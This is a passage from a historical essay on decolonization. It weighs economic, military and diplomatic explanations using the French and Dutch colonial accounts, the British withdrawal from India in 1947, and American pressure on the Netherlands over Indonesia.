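According to a review in Reviews in History, Frank Heinlein's book on British policy rejects the argument that calculations of economic or strategic benefit influenced the transfer of power. Hopkins's reading seems to fit the audit better than either Heinlein's or the popular story, provided it is kept modest. It can explain why the Treasury did not object in 1960, but not why Macmillan acted then.

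The accounts also left out some disadvantages of empire that worried officials but that nobody could measure in pounds. BDEEP's *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire*, an earlier set of official documents, records that in 1954 W. G. Wilson of the Colonial Office argued that foreign hostility to colonialism was already "a concrete and important factor" in Britain's relations with other governments.

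### Jacques Marseille and the French taxpayer

French historians have had a sharper version of this argument since 1984, when Jacques Marseille published *Empire colonial et capitalisme français: histoire d'un divorce*. Marseille began as a Marxist who expected to show that the empire had served French capitalism well. He largely showed this for the period before about 1930, but found that from then on the firms most attached to the empire were in declining industries, such as cotton textiles, which sold there behind tariffs because they could not compete elsewhere. Chemical and engineering firms looked increasingly to Europe. He concluded that by the 1950s modern French business could do without the empire, and that the protected market was holding back the rest of the economy.

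Marseille also argued that the colonies were a heavy drain on French money. Most of them bought more than they sold, and because a country's payments to and from the rest of the world must balance, money must have come in to cover the difference. Marseille inferred that it came from French grants, loans and investments, which would have earned more at home.

Cogneau and colleagues used budgets and loan records to trace the money that financed the colonies' trade deficit, and found that it came mostly from French military spending. Over the whole colonial period, the trade deficit was 5.1 percent of the colonies' GDP, while French military spending inside the colonies, much of it soldiers' pay, was 6.7 percent. Civil subsidies were much smaller. The researchers had to guess how much of the military budget France spent locally, and mostly assumed 90 percent in peacetime and half during the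 wars of independence. Assuming half throughout lowers the military figure to 5.1 percent, which still matches the deficit.

That undermines Marseille's claim about the drain. His finding about declining and modern industries rests on separate evidence, although Samir Saul has disputed that French investments in North Africa became less profitable after the war. Cogneau and colleagues also find that private money flowed out of all the colonies in the years before independence, so some of the "divorce" of the 1950s may have been owners getting out because they expected the empire to end.

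The whole French empire cost France 1.3 percent of its GDP on average between 1833 and 1962, and 82 percent of this was military. The cost was 0.6 percent of GDP between the world wars and 3.2 percent from 1946 to 1962. At the height of the fighting in Indochina and Algeria, the empire took up to 16 percent of central government spending. The cost rose sharply mainly because Vietnamese and Algerians fought to end French rule and the French government fought back.

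French West Africa, where there was no such war, cost France very little. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculates that it took 0.29 percent of French public expenditure between 1844 and 1957, with 0.24 percent going to the military and central administration and 0.05 percent to development. France supplied about 2 percent of the colony's public revenue. West Africans paid nearly all the cost of the colonial administration, including the high salaries of its French officials.

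### Cartier's campaign and the Dutch example

In August and September 1956, after touring French Africa, the journalist Raymond Cartier argued in *Paris Match*, a mass-market weekly, that France was squandering money in Africa that it needed at home, and that it would get neither profit nor gratitude in return. His view later acquired the slogan "Corrèze before the Zambezi", after a poor rural district in central France and an African river on which France had never had a colony. Cartier did not sympathise with African nationalism, which made him more useful to conservatives, who could now give up the empire on patriotic grounds.

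Huillery's average does not quite refute Cartier, because it covers more than a century and he was complaining about the last ten years. Spending had risen, as his readers believed. In 1946 France set up FIDES, a fund for public investment in the colonies, and in its early years French civil subsidies reached 10 percent of GDP in West and Equatorial Africa. But the cost to France was far smaller than his readers thought. Between 1946 and 1960 the empire outside Algeria and Indochina cost 0.69 percent of French GDP, and military spending made up 0.40 points of that. The remaining 0.3 percent or so covered all the schools, harbours and hospitals Cartier objected to, and American Marshall Plan grants paid for part of it.

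Cartier's best evidence came from the Netherlands. He wrote that the Dutch had lost the East Indies in the worst possible way, yet within a few years were more prosperous than before. He doubted that they would have done so well if they had had to build dams in Sumatra and pay family allowances to polygamists in Borneo instead of draining the Zuiderzee and modernizing their factories.

The Dutch had expected the loss of the Indies to ruin them. "The Indies lost, disaster born" was a slogan from before the First World War, and in 1945 statistics seemed to support it. The economists J. B. D. Derksen and Jan Tinbergen estimated that the Indies had contributed about 14 percent of Dutch national income in 1938, including indirect effects. Cogneau and colleagues cite Angus Maddison's figures, which put Indonesia's export surplus between 1868 and 1938 at 5.5 to 8 percent of Dutch GDP, far more in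 proportion than Britain drew from India. But after the Netherlands transferred sovereignty in December 1949, its economy grew by nearly 5 percent a year through the 1950s, with very low unemployment.

Those estimates may have been right about 1938, but they measured income connected with the Indies, some of which the Dutch could replace after losing the colony. An engineer who no longer went to Java, for example, could work for Philips in Eindhoven. The economic break was also more gradual than the political one. Dutch companies kept their plantations until Indonesia seized them in 1957, and the new state took over more than four billion guilders of colonial debt. Dutch growth is good evidence that a country could survive losing a colony, but poor evidence that losing one makes a country rich, because Marshall aid and the German recovery also contributed.

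The Dutch case is hard to reconcile with the theory that empires ended because they stopped being profitable. The Dutch government thought Indonesia was vital and fought two campaigns to keep it, but lost it anyway. The Dutch discovered that they could manage without the colony only after losing it. Their experience then mattered in France, where the journalist Raymond Cartier could cite the Netherlands as a country that had lost its empire and prospered.

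### How equality became expensive

The family allowances Cartier joked about were a real issue in French Africa. Frederick Cooper's *Decolonization and African Society* (1996) traces how African workers came to claim them.

His story begins with a wave of strikes and riots in the Caribbean and Africa in the 1930s, which convinced officials that colonial rule needed a better justification. Britain passed Colonial Development and Welfare Acts in 1940 and 1945, and promised £120 million over ten years in the second. France created FIDES, abolished forced labour and made its African subjects citizens. Both governments wanted more productive colonies and wanted to be able to tell critics that empire was good for the people in it.

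French officials also wanted a settled, skilled African workforce, modelled on the one in France. African union leaders used this aim to argue that African workers, as French citizens doing the jobs of French workers, should have French pay and benefits. A general strike spread through Dakar in January 1946, and in October 1947 railway workers across French West Africa began a strike that lasted more than five months on most lines. A labour code of 1952 gave wage earners a forty-hour week and paid holidays, and family allowances followed in 1956. Officials could bargain over each item, but they could hardly reject the principle, because equality within a greater France was by then their own argument for staying.

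Cooper quotes Pierre-Henri Teitgen, until recently the minister for overseas France, telling the National Assembly in March 1956 that giving Africans equal wages and social benefits would require the French to accept a fall of 25 to 30 percent in their standard of living. If anything, that estimate was low. At the empire's largest, the colonies had twice France's population and about a fifth of its GDP, so sharing the combined income evenly would have cut the average French income by 60 percent. Nobody was proposing that, but it shows why equality alarmed politicians who had willingly voted to build dams.

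Three months after Teitgen's speech, parliament passed a framework law that gave the African territories elected governments with control over their own budgets. Civil servants who wanted Parisian pay now had to ask an African minister, who would have to raise the money from African taxpayers. Several of these ministers were former union men, and they soon came to favor restraint on pay. In Cooper's account, the law was a large step toward ending the empire, and the French took it partly to avoid the cost of higher pay.

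This cost came from the railwaymen's demand for equality within the empire, which was harder to afford than the independence nationalists wanted. The demand had this effect only because the railwaymen could stop the trains. Britain was less exposed to such demands because it had promised its subjects development and eventual self-government but had not promised to pay them what British workers earned.

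The weakness in the argument is that the large expense never materialized. Civil subsidies to the whole French empire, including Algeria, averaged 0.45 percent of French GDP after 1946. Teitgen was frightened by a forecast, and it is hard to know how many of his colleagues believed it or would have found a way to keep agreeing in principle while refusing in practice.

### Whether governments left when the accounts turned

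France left Algeria last, although Algeria accounted for half of everything France spent on the empire between 1833 and 1962. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that France let its colonies go as each became too expensive. It left Morocco and Tunisia in 1956, after spending 10 and 4 percent of the total on them. By the end of 1960 it had also left Madagascar and its territories south of the Sahara, which together accounted for 13 percent. Indochina, with a fifth of the total, did go early, but only after eight years of war and a military defeat. Portugal spent even more in proportion to its income on its African wars and kept fighting until 1974.

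Britain kept some territories even though it knew they had no material value to it. In February 1958, officials working on another of Macmillan's reviews accepted that British Honduras had no economic or strategic value, but advised against withdrawal because they thought it would leave a vacuum and unsettle other colonies. When ministers discussed the review that June, only the Chancellor protested that Britain was trying to do too much in too many places. British Honduras, now Belize, became independent in 1981.

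A defender of the economic explanation can answer that governments act on the costs they expect. France may have left West Africa at little cost in 1960 because it had seen what staying in Algeria cost, and Britain may have drawn the same lesson for Kenya. This is quite plausible and would explain why the colonies that cost little became independent in quick succession. But the expected cost depends on how many people a minister thinks will fight for independence.

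French president Charles de Gaulle made the clearest statement that an empire no longer paid. At a press conference in April 1961, he said that Algeria cost France, to put it mildly, more than it brought in, and that decolonization was in France's interest and was therefore its policy. He had offered the Algerians self-determination a year and a half earlier. Most of the cost came from the war France had been fighting since 1954 against Algerians who wanted independence.

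## India from 1939 to 1947

India was the largest colony in any empire, had the strongest nationalist movement, and became independent two years after a war that left Britain deep in debt, so in outline it fits every explanation of decolonization. The order of events is more useful for choosing between these explanations, because ministers cannot have decided something in response to a crisis that came later.

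### What Congress had won by 1939

Very few British people lived in India. Brown (2013), in *The making and breaking of states*, cites the 1921 census figure of just under 157,000 Europeans among 247 million people in the provinces under direct British rule. Most of the European men were officials or soldiers. Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers did nearly all the work of government, and the British courted landlords, lawyers and other notables with honours, access to officials and seats in legislatures. India is one of the places that Robinson's theory of intermediaries fits best.

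Mohandas Gandhi had made much the same point in 1909, when he wrote that the English stayed in India only because Indians kept them there. As leader of Congress from 1920, he organized campaigns in which Indians boycotted elections, refused taxes and sought arrest. In 1930 he chose to defy the salt tax, which brought in too little for its loss to hurt the government, but which everyone who cooked paid. The campaigns of 1920–22 and 1930–34 filled the jails and drew in peasants and townspeople with grievances of their own, but neither ended British rule.

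The reforms of 1935 put the provinces under ministers answerable to elected assemblies. After the elections of 1937, Congress formed governments in seven of the eleven provinces, and later in an eighth. London still controlled the central government, and provincial governors could dismiss their ministers and rule through officials.

Brown thinks that this devolution seemed to have restored a working system of British alliances, and that the nationalist movement had not by itself made British rule impossible. That seems right for 1939, though the new allies were politicians who wanted to govern India themselves. That September the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, announced, without consulting any of them, that India was at war. The Congress ministries resigned in protest, the governors took over their provinces, and the officials kept working.

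### What the war changed

The Indian Army grew from about 200,000 men in 1939 to more than two million in 1945, all of them volunteers. An army that size needed far more officers than Britain could send, so many of the new ones were Indian.

The Indian Civil Service, the small corps that filled the senior administrative posts, was short of Europeans before the war. *Manpower Shortage and the End of Colonialism* (1973) documents a propaganda drive in 1936 to attract them. In 1939 the service had 599 Europeans and 587 Indians, and by 1941 Indians were in the majority. Recruiters found only four Europeans that year and told Delhi that the supply of qualified candidates was practically exhausted.

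India had also long been Britain's debtor. Krishna, in *India's Sterling Assets*, puts the Indian government's prewar foreign debt at more than 400 crore rupees, or about £300 million, and its annual payments to Britain at about £30 million. The war made Britain the debtor. Under a 1939 agreement, India paid for its own defence and Britain paid for what India contributed to the war elsewhere. When an Indian factory made boots for soldiers in Libya, the Indian government paid the factory in rupees, and Britain credited India's central bank with pounds. India could spend few of those pounds during the war because Britain had little to sell.

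The resulting credits were India's sterling balances. They had reached about £745 million by May 1944 (Hansard 1944) and stood at £1,160 million in August 1947 (Hansard 1949). The 1947 balance was about a third of Britain's wartime sterling debt, which Hussain (2025), in *Decolonisation, Unstable Sovereignties and Development*, puts at £3.5 billion. The Indian government issued rupees to buy supplies for the army, prices rose steeply, and people could afford less. In Bengal in 1943, the rising price of rice contributed to a famine that killed perhaps three million people.

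Britain's debt to India gave it no obvious reason to leave, although the debt is often part of the argument that Britain could no longer afford India. India could not call in the loan, since the balances were in London and the British government, which still ruled India, decided how fast to release them. India's change from debtor to creditor did remove one reason for staying, which was the fear that a nationalist government would refuse to pay what India owed to British investors. British and Indian officials negotiated over the balances separately from the transfer of power, and signed an interim agreement on 14 August 1947, the day before independence.

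### The offer and the revolt of 1942

In early 1942 Japan took Singapore and Rangoon, and an invasion of India looked possible. A few months earlier, Churchill had denied that the Atlantic Charter's promise of self-government applied to India. Now he sent Sir Stafford Cripps, a left-wing member of his war cabinet, to Delhi with an offer. Brown says that pressure from the United States triggered the offer.

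Cripps offered Indians an assembly that would write a constitution as soon as the war ended. The new state could leave the Commonwealth, and any province that disliked the constitution could stay out and form its own state. The right to stay out was a concession to Muhammad Ali Jinnah's Muslim League, which had been demanding separate Muslim states since 1940. Congress turned the offer down, partly because it let provinces stay out and partly because Britain would keep control of defence during the war. But the British government kept repeating that the offer was still open, and from then on every official in India had reason to think that the British would leave after the war.

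In August 1942 Congress demanded that the British leave India at once. Police arrested its leaders on the morning of 9 August, before they had organized anything, and the revolt that followed was carried out largely by students and peasants. They cut telegraph wires, pulled up railway track and attacked police stations. On 18 August the commander-in-chief, Archibald Wavell, reported to London that the situation was improving. But in *Telegram from the Commander-in-Chief in India concerning the riots in India*, Wavell (1942) also reported that the main road and railways out of Patna were still cut, saboteurs were moving into country away from the troops, and towns might run short of coal.

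The government used more than fifty battalions, jailed at least 60,000 people and crushed the revolt within six weeks, according to Defense Media Network. The Wire's *Quit India* gives the official toll to the end of November as 1,008 killed and 3,275 seriously injured, and adds that popular estimates were much higher. Britain had these soldiers in India because of the Japanese threat. Without the war, there would have been about 70,000 British troops in the country.

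Congress's defeat in 1942 is strong evidence against the view that mass nationalism had made India ungovernable. Congress had most of its popular support, a weak and distracted opponent, and as strong a grievance against foreign rule as it would ever have, yet it lost in six weeks. A mass movement could not end British rule on its own while the government had enough troops and its Indian police and soldiers obeyed orders.

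This was an imperfect test, because Congress's leaders were in jail and could not direct the revolt. The Muslim League took no part, and *The Indian Nation In 1942* attributes the relative quiet of Madras partly to open opposition from C. Rajagopalachari, the most important Congress leader in the south. Banglapedia's *Quit India Movement, 1942* reports that some high Indian officials secretly helped the rebels, which the government could survive only because they were few. Still, most Indian officials stayed loyal five months after Cripps had told them that the British intended to leave. The promise did not ruin the administration in 1942, when the war was far from over and its outcome was uncertain.

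### Money and soldiers after the war

Japan's sudden surrender in August 1945 ended Lend-Lease, the American programme that had supplied Britain since 1941 without immediate payment. British negotiators in Washington explained that exports were at 40 percent of their 1938 level and income from overseas investments had halved. The United States lent $3.75 billion over fifty years at 2 percent. It also required Britain to make sterling earned in current trade convertible into dollars, which Britain did in July 1947.

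*British Overseas Military Commitments 1945-47* describes how the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, warned the cabinet in February 1946 that without drastic cuts in military spending abroad it would have to reduce rations and employment. The economist John Maynard Keynes told ministers that they were "going down the drain at a great pace". Ministers largely ignored both men. For a while this seemed justified, since the deficit for 1946 was less than half the £750 million that the negotiators had forecast.

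The order of events fits poorly with the argument that financial collapse made Britain leave India. By the end of December 1946, ministers had agreed to announce when Britain would leave. The coal shortage that put two million people out of work came in the following two months. The run on the pound that followed convertibility came in July and August 1947, after Britain had published its plan for independence and partition. The article concludes that economic strain made it urgent to cut something overseas, but did not determine what to cut or when.

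Ministers knew in 1946 that Britain's finances might get worse, because Dalton and Keynes had told them. But the government still kept more than 200,000 troops in Germany and was taking on new commitments elsewhere in the empire. India was also an odd place to start saving money, because before the war Indian taxpayers had paid for most of the British garrison as well as for their own army, which gave Britain a reserve of about 250,000 men.

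Exhaustion is a better explanation if it means a shortage of soldiers. In June 1946 the cabinet's Defence Committee estimated that Britain would need five more divisions if it went back on independence and the Indian forces became disaffected. Two would have to come from Greece, one from Germany, one from the Middle East and one from the Italian border, and more troops would have to replace the Indians serving in Burma and Malaya. Meanwhile conscripts were going home, as MPs of all parties demanded, and the number of British troops in India fell from 80,000 in October 1946 to about 63,000 in January 1947.

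Even with a bigger American loan, British voters who had accepted conscription to defeat Germany and Japan were unlikely to accept years more of it to hold down India, whose independence their government had promised.

### Whether Indian forces would obey

The estimate of five divisions depended on how Indian soldiers and sailors would behave, and two episodes in the winter of 1945–46 gave the British reason to worry.

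During the war the nationalist Subhas Chandra Bose led the Indian National Army, recruited largely from prisoners the Japanese had taken in Malaya and Singapore. It did little damage to the British in battle, but in November 1945 the government began a court martial of three of its officers, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, in Delhi's Red Fort for waging war against the King. The trial united the government's opponents. Congress had not supported Bose's alliance with Japan, but it organized the defence, and crowds rioted in Calcutta. The court sentenced the three men to transportation for life. The commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, remitted the sentences in January and told senior officers that enforcing them would have caused chaos in the country and probably mutiny in the army.

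On 18 February 1946, sailors of the Royal Indian Navy in Bombay went on strike over bad food, low pay and racial abuse. The strike became a mutiny that spread to Karachi and other ports and involved up to 20,000 men. Congress and Muslim League leaders persuaded them to surrender within a week. The leaders expected to inherit the armed forces soon and did not want sailors to get used to disobeying.

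The cabinet had decided in January to send three ministers to negotiate independence, and it announced the mission on 19 February, the day after the mutiny began. The mutiny therefore cannot have caused that decision, although popular histories often say that it drove the British out. It probably did make ministers less willing to reverse the decision, because they would now have to assume that some Indian units would refuse orders if Britain tried to stay on by force.

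The army itself had not mutinied, and it still had many British officers, 10,184 in June 1947 according to Hansard (1947). Most Indian troops would probably have obeyed orders to disperse a riot in 1946. It is much less certain that they would have fought for years against a government-in-waiting that was likely to become their employer, and nobody in London wanted to test this.

### How ministers arrived at a date

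Labour had promised India self-government before winning the election of July 1945. Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, had served on a parliamentary commission on India in the 1920s and knew the subject well. The mission he sent in March 1946, which included Cripps, spent over three months trying to get Congress and the League to agree on a loose federation. The two parties came close, but then they interpreted the scheme differently and the agreement collapsed.

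The League called a day of "direct action" for 16 August. In Calcutta, Hindus and Muslims killed one another for several days. In *Wavell's Breakdown Plan, 1945-47*, Chawla quotes Wavell's figures of 4,400 dead, 16,000 injured and more than 100,000 homeless. The violence spread to rural Bengal and Bihar that autumn. It was not directed at the British, but they were responsible for stopping it, and the policemen they relied on increasingly took sides.

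Wavell, Viceroy since 1943, brought Congress leaders into an interim government in September 1946 without waiting for the League. Shah, in *Cabinet Mission*, attributes this to fear of mass action. Congress therefore still had leverage. The threat of another revolt was enough to get its leaders into office, where they could stop the recruitment of British officials and give orders to the Indian ones.

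Wavell believed that Britain could not control India beyond the spring of 1948. He drew up a Breakdown Plan in case negotiations failed. British officials and troops would leave four Hindu-majority provinces (Bombay, Madras, Orissa and the Central Provinces) and concentrate in the north, then leave the rest of the country by 31 March 1948. On the last night of 1946 he wrote in his journal that the British were "simply running on the momentum of our previous prestige".

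Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, called Wavell's attitude defeatist, and in January 1947 the cabinet's India committee rejected the plan as too much like a military retreat. The ministers said withdrawal should be a voluntary transfer of power to a democratic government. Attlee then dismissed Wavell but adopted the most important part of his advice. On 20 February he told the Commons that Britain would transfer power by June 1948, less than three months after the date Wavell had proposed, whether or not the Indian parties had agreed. Hansard (1947) records Churchill repeatedly asking why the Viceroy was being removed, and Attlee refusing to tell him.

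On 5 March, Cripps defended the decision in a speech printed in Hansard's *India Government Policy*. He said Britain could enlarge the civil service and the garrison only if it meant to stay for fifteen to twenty years, because rebuilding the services would take at least that long. Otherwise it had to set a date to leave. He dismissed staying as "both undesirable and impracticable", which leaves open whether Labour would have given up India if it could have held it.

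Attlee's private note of November 1946 is better evidence of his thinking than a speech in Parliament. Brown summarizes his four reasons for not trying to restore British control: British and foreign opinion would not tolerate it, Britain had too few troops worldwide, the troops probably would not fight in such a cause, and the administration was too weak. The troop shortage and the weak administration were physical limits, while the other two reasons were largely about what British and foreign people thought was right. Attlee did not rank the four, and each would have been less serious without the others.

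The Conservatives' position also helps to show how much depended on Labour. By 1947 the leaders of neither party proposed to keep India. Sir John Anderson, a former governor of Bengal, moved an opposition amendment to Cripps's motion that reaffirmed self-government "as soon as possible" but objected to the fixed date. Lord Halifax, a Conservative former Viceroy, said in the Lords that he could not oppose the government's decision. A government under Churchill would probably have delayed independence, and it might have had to fight.

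### Could a solvent Britain have stayed?

Even if Britain had come out of the war with its savings intact and been willing to pay for a larger garrison, it would still have needed Indians to collect taxes, run the courts and command the police.

India's civil service lost fewer Europeans than the usual story of collapse suggests. In March 1946 it had 629 Indians and 560 Europeans, only 39 fewer Europeans than in 1939 (Hansard 1946). A year later it had about 500 Europeans. But many of the Europeans were past retirement, and emergency wartime rules had kept them in their jobs. The Indian officers, as Cripps explained, naturally looked to the parties that would soon control their careers.

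An Indian magistrate who was 35 in 1946 could expect to work for another twenty years, but the British had said that they would leave as soon as Indians agreed on a constitution. Elected ministers already governed his province. Doubling his salary would not have changed who he thought would decide his promotion in 1955. To win him back, Britain would have had to withdraw its promise, remove the ministers he worked for, and convince him that the next British election would not reverse the policy again. More money could have paid for new European officers, but they took years to become useful. The government started a scheme to recruit more of them in 1945 but dropped it in June 1946 after Indian politicians objected.

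Britain might have looked for other partners. The princes still ruled about a third of the subcontinent, but they had little influence outside their own states. In the Punjab, where the army had recruited most heavily, the Unionist Party of Muslim, Hindu and Sikh landowners had been the sort of intermediary Robinson described, and had easily won the 1937 election. In 1946 it won about twenty of 175 seats. The Muslim League took most of the province's Muslim seats, having already won every Muslim seat in the central legislature.

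The Muslim League was the remaining possible partner for the British. Jinnah had cooperated with the war effort, and he feared a Congress government more than he disliked the British. With his help, a rich and determined Britain could perhaps have held parts of the north for some years. Britain would have had to concede Pakistan in return, and the League could not have secured Madras or Bombay. Holding those without Congress would have meant ruling by force. France later used over 400,000 soldiers against a rising among fewer than ten million Algerians. At that ratio, India's 400 million people would have required about 17 million soldiers. The comparison is crude, since most Indians would not have fought, but it suggests why the British had always depended on Indian cooperation.

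So the answer is probably no, at least for India as a whole. The resource Britain lacked in 1946 was a belief among Indian officials, soldiers and politicians that its rule had a future, and Britain itself had done much to destroy that belief. Britain made the 1942 offer in response to Japanese victories, American pressure and the strength of Congress. Once public, the offer changed what every Indian in government service had reason to expect. Wavell later told the King that it marked an irreversible stage in Britain's loss of power.

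### Necessary causes and the date

Mass nationalism looks necessary for Indian independence in the 1940s. In 1946 Britain, though impoverished, was rebuilding its administration in African colonies where no movement was yet strong enough to stop it, and it would surely have done the same in India if it could. Without Congress, magistrates would have had no other authority to look to, and no ministers would have objected to new European recruits. But the movement's defeat in 1942 shows that it could not win independence without help.

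The war was necessary for independence to come as early as it did. It took British recruits away from the civil service, led to the Cripps offer, and left Britain with commitments from Greece to Malaya and soldiers who wanted to go home. British rule would probably have ended eventually without the war. Britain had accepted self-government as a goal in 1917 and dominion status in 1929, without setting a date for either. The arrangement of 1937 might have lasted another ten or twenty years, but that is a guess, and there is no good way to narrow it.

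Debt seems to have mattered much less than the shortage of soldiers and officials. Labour's convictions made it easier for Britain to leave India and may have spared both countries a war, but Attlee was carrying out an offer that Churchill had made.

Britain originally set June 1948 as the date for its withdrawal from India mainly because its administration there was shrinking. Wavell had calculated how long the administration could last, and the ministers who rejected his plan chose a date within three months of his estimate. Communal violence made it more dangerous to wait, since Britain would be responsible for massacres it could not prevent. Attlee also hoped that a deadline would force the parties to compromise.

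It did not produce the united India he wanted. Lord Mountbatten, the last Viceroy, arrived in March 1947 and soon gave up on a federation. On 3 June Attlee announced a plan for partition and said that the Indian leaders had received it favourably. Mountbatten brought independence forward to 15 August, ten months ahead of the deadline. Congress accepted partition partly to get a strong central government quickly, and the League accepted a smaller Pakistan than it had demanded. Britain's finances did not require partition.

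## Diplomatic records of pressure from other powers

American pressure helped produce the Cripps offer to India in 1942, and some accounts of decolonization treat the superpowers as its main cause. If the United States or the Soviet Union forced the Europeans out, the diplomatic files should contain the evidence, because diplomats record who threatened whom, with what, and when. They seldom explain why they thought a threat was justified, since their colleagues usually shared their reasons.

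### An empire on American credit

Louis and Robinson (1994) argued in *The Imperialism of Decolonization* that the United States propped up the British Empire before helping to replace it. Britain came out of the war unable to pay for its empire, and American loans, Marshall aid and military protection kept it going. American officials disliked colonies but objected more to the prospect of Soviet influence in them, and they did not want to garrison the Middle East or Africa themselves. Later, especially after the Suez crisis, the two governments replaced colonial rule with aid, trade, bases and defence treaties, which gave them influence over the new states without the expense of governing them.

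The title recalls a 1953 article in which Robinson and Gallagher argued that Victorian Britain annexed territory mainly where it could not get what it wanted through trade and influence. On this view, decolonization was partly a return to the older method of trade and influence. This view also extends Robinson's theory of intermediaries, since a nationalist prime minister who accepts aid and leases out an airfield makes a bargain rather like a chief's, though on much better terms.

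According to a review in The Spectator (1978), Louis found in an earlier book that President Roosevelt hoped to dissolve the British Empire, partly through international trusteeship, but that from about 1943 American policy tended to support the empire for the sake of security. In a 1982 essay quoted by Nwaubani (2003), Louis and Robinson called the United States a "guarantor of Europe's remaining colonies" that nevertheless insisted on progress towards independence.

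Louis and Robinson's thesis covers both American support for empire and American pressure against it, so it risks fitting any evidence. But if it is right, the files should show American officials backing a colonial government while the alternative looked communist or chaotic, then changing sides once a reliable local successor appeared. Indonesia is a good test case, although it was a Dutch colony and Louis and Robinson were writing about Britain.

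### How Washington changed sides in Indonesia

Indonesian nationalists proclaimed a republic in August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender. President Sukarno asked President Truman for support in October, and Prime Minister Sutan Sjahrir tried again in December, but neither received any. *American Visions of the Netherlands East Indies/Indonesia* (Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg 2002) explains that American officials cared more about the recovery of the Netherlands, a loyal ally in a Europe with strong communist parties, than about supporting the republic.

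The United States called itself neutral but helped the Dutch. In 1946 Dutch soldiers in Java were driving US Army jeeps, and some wore US Marine uniforms. The Dutch government spent a $26 million American credit meant for its army in Europe on weapons for use in Indonesia, and Washington did not publicly object. Marshall aid included an allocation for the Indies but nothing for the areas held by the Indonesian republic, which the Dutch were blockading.

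In July 1947 the Dutch army attacked the Indonesian republic in what the Dutch government called a police action. *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49* (Van der Eng, 1988) uses Dutch cabinet minutes and American records to trace what followed. According to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of the article, one aim of the attack was to show the Americans that the colony was stable enough to deserve a loan. Instead, the attack won sympathy for the republic, and the UN Security Council set up a committee, with an American member, to help the two sides negotiate.

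Three Americans held that post in turn, and all three came to favour the Indonesians. The second, Coert du Bois, thought they were "engaged in a struggle resembling our own revolution against British rule". The third, Merle Cochran, insisted that nobody could have arrived with a friendlier attitude towards the Netherlands. Dutch negotiators also harmed their own case. An American economist on the committee's staff remembered one as a "bully boy" who treated Indonesians with contempt.

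Officials in Washington paid more attention to these reports in 1948, when they began to fear the spread of communism in Southeast Asia. That May the Soviet Union announced that it would exchange consuls with the republic. Mohammad Hatta, by then prime minister, promised the Americans that no exchange would take place while he was in office, and recalled the envoy who had negotiated it. He also told them, falsely, that his government had not known of the envoy's instructions. Sukarno had in fact authorized the envoy to make such agreements. Hatta knew what the Americans wanted to hear, so a historian who reads only their side of the correspondence will get the version he gave them.

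On 18 September 1948 communists seized the Javanese town of Madiun. Sukarno told radio listeners to choose between him and the communist leader, Muso, and his government moved at once against the revolt. The Dutch had told Washington for years that the Indonesian republic was a front for Moscow, but few American officials believed this after the government acted against the communists. The officials were still worried, and a *Memorandum for the President* (1948), written four days after the revolt began, warned that the deadlock in negotiations was strengthening the communists and that the Dutch seemed ready to attack.

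The United States already supported a transfer of sovereignty in Indonesia before the communist revolt at Madiun, which *The PKI-FDR Uprising of 1948 and US Policy Regarding the Dutch-Indonesian Dispute* (2009) treats as an important turning point in American policy. On 10 September, eight days before the revolt, Cochran had proposed elections and a transfer of sovereignty by July 1949, and the Secretary of State, George Marshall, reported that every part of the American government concerned thought this fair. When the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, came to Washington that month to object, Marshall gave him less than an hour. Hatta's government had helped bring about the new policy by standing up to the communists over the summer, and its response at Madiun made the policy much harder to reverse.

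*American Foreign Policy and the End of Dutch Colonial Rule* opens with George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, telling Marshall on 17 December that Indonesia was probably "the most crucial issue at the moment in our struggle with the Kremlin". Two days later the Dutch attacked again and captured Sukarno, Hatta and most of the cabinet.

### The threat over aid

Many histories, including Klose's, say that the Dutch left Indonesia partly because the United States threatened to cancel their Marshall aid. Van der Eng found that neither the offer of aid in June 1947 nor the apparent threat to stop it in December 1948 prevented a Dutch attack. After the second attack, the Americans suspended new aid for Indonesia but not for the Netherlands. The suspension was largely symbolic, because they had already authorized $61 million of Indonesia's $64 million and kept delivering it.

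A threat to future military aid seems to have worried the Dutch more. In January 1949 the Security Council called on them to restore the republic's government. On 5 March the American diplomat Averell Harriman told Stikker that the United States might have to refuse the Netherlands arms until it reached a settlement. In *The Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia*, sent four days later, the new Secretary of State, Acheson (1949), told Cochran that the warning was not a "big stick" and that he should avoid using it as direct leverage. According to a US State Department cable, Stikker had already taken the warning as pressure to obey the Security Council. By 12 March he had informally proposed returning the republican leaders to their capital.

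The Dutch response was quick enough to suggest that the warning worked, whatever Acheson intended. But Hans Hirschfeld, the official in charge of Marshall aid in The Hague, was already arguing that Dutch companies would be safer in an independent Indonesia that guaranteed their property than in a colony at war. This was a large change for a government that had expected to go bankrupt without the Indies. Republican soldiers were also still fighting as guerrillas in the countryside, and the cabinets of the two largest federal states the Dutch had set up as alternatives to the republic had resigned in protest at the attack. Diplomatic files tend to understate the guerrillas' part because guerrillas rarely wrote to foreign ministries.

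Acheson and Stikker met on 31 March, four days before they were due to sign the North Atlantic Treaty. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) records Acheson saying that without a settlement there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for Dutch military supplies. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing, though at the end of the meeting he asked whether to give his speech at the signing in English or Dutch. When the Dutch ambassador complained that conditions on aid should apply to everyone, Acheson told him that this was a matter of "hard political facts", not principle.

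Members of Congress and their voters believed, in Acheson's words, that "the Dutch were wrong", and Acheson presented their belief as a political constraint he had to work around. A historian could classify this conversation as evidence of material pressure, because the threat concerned weapons, or of the influence of norms, because Americans were making the threat over an act they considered aggression. The memorandum does not explain why they considered it aggression, when many of them had been content a year earlier for their government to supply the same army.

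Strategic interest also depended on Asian objections to colonial rule. *Consequences of Dutch Police*, an intelligence assessment of the second attack (posted online in 2024), warned that the attack might create an anti-American bloc in Asia and had given the Soviet Union a powerful subject for propaganda. Neither of these practical dangers would have existed without those objections.

The Dutch transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949. The sequence fits Louis and Robinson's prediction fairly well. The Americans paid for part of the Dutch effort until they trusted Hatta, which probably prolonged the war. They then put pressure on the Dutch, which helped to end the war sooner.

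### Paying for the French war in Indochina

Ho Chi Minh also asked Truman for help in 1945 and received no answer. He quoted the American Declaration of Independence when he declared Vietnam independent, so his claim to American sympathy was at least as good as Sukarno's. But he was a communist, and the United States ended up paying for the war against him.

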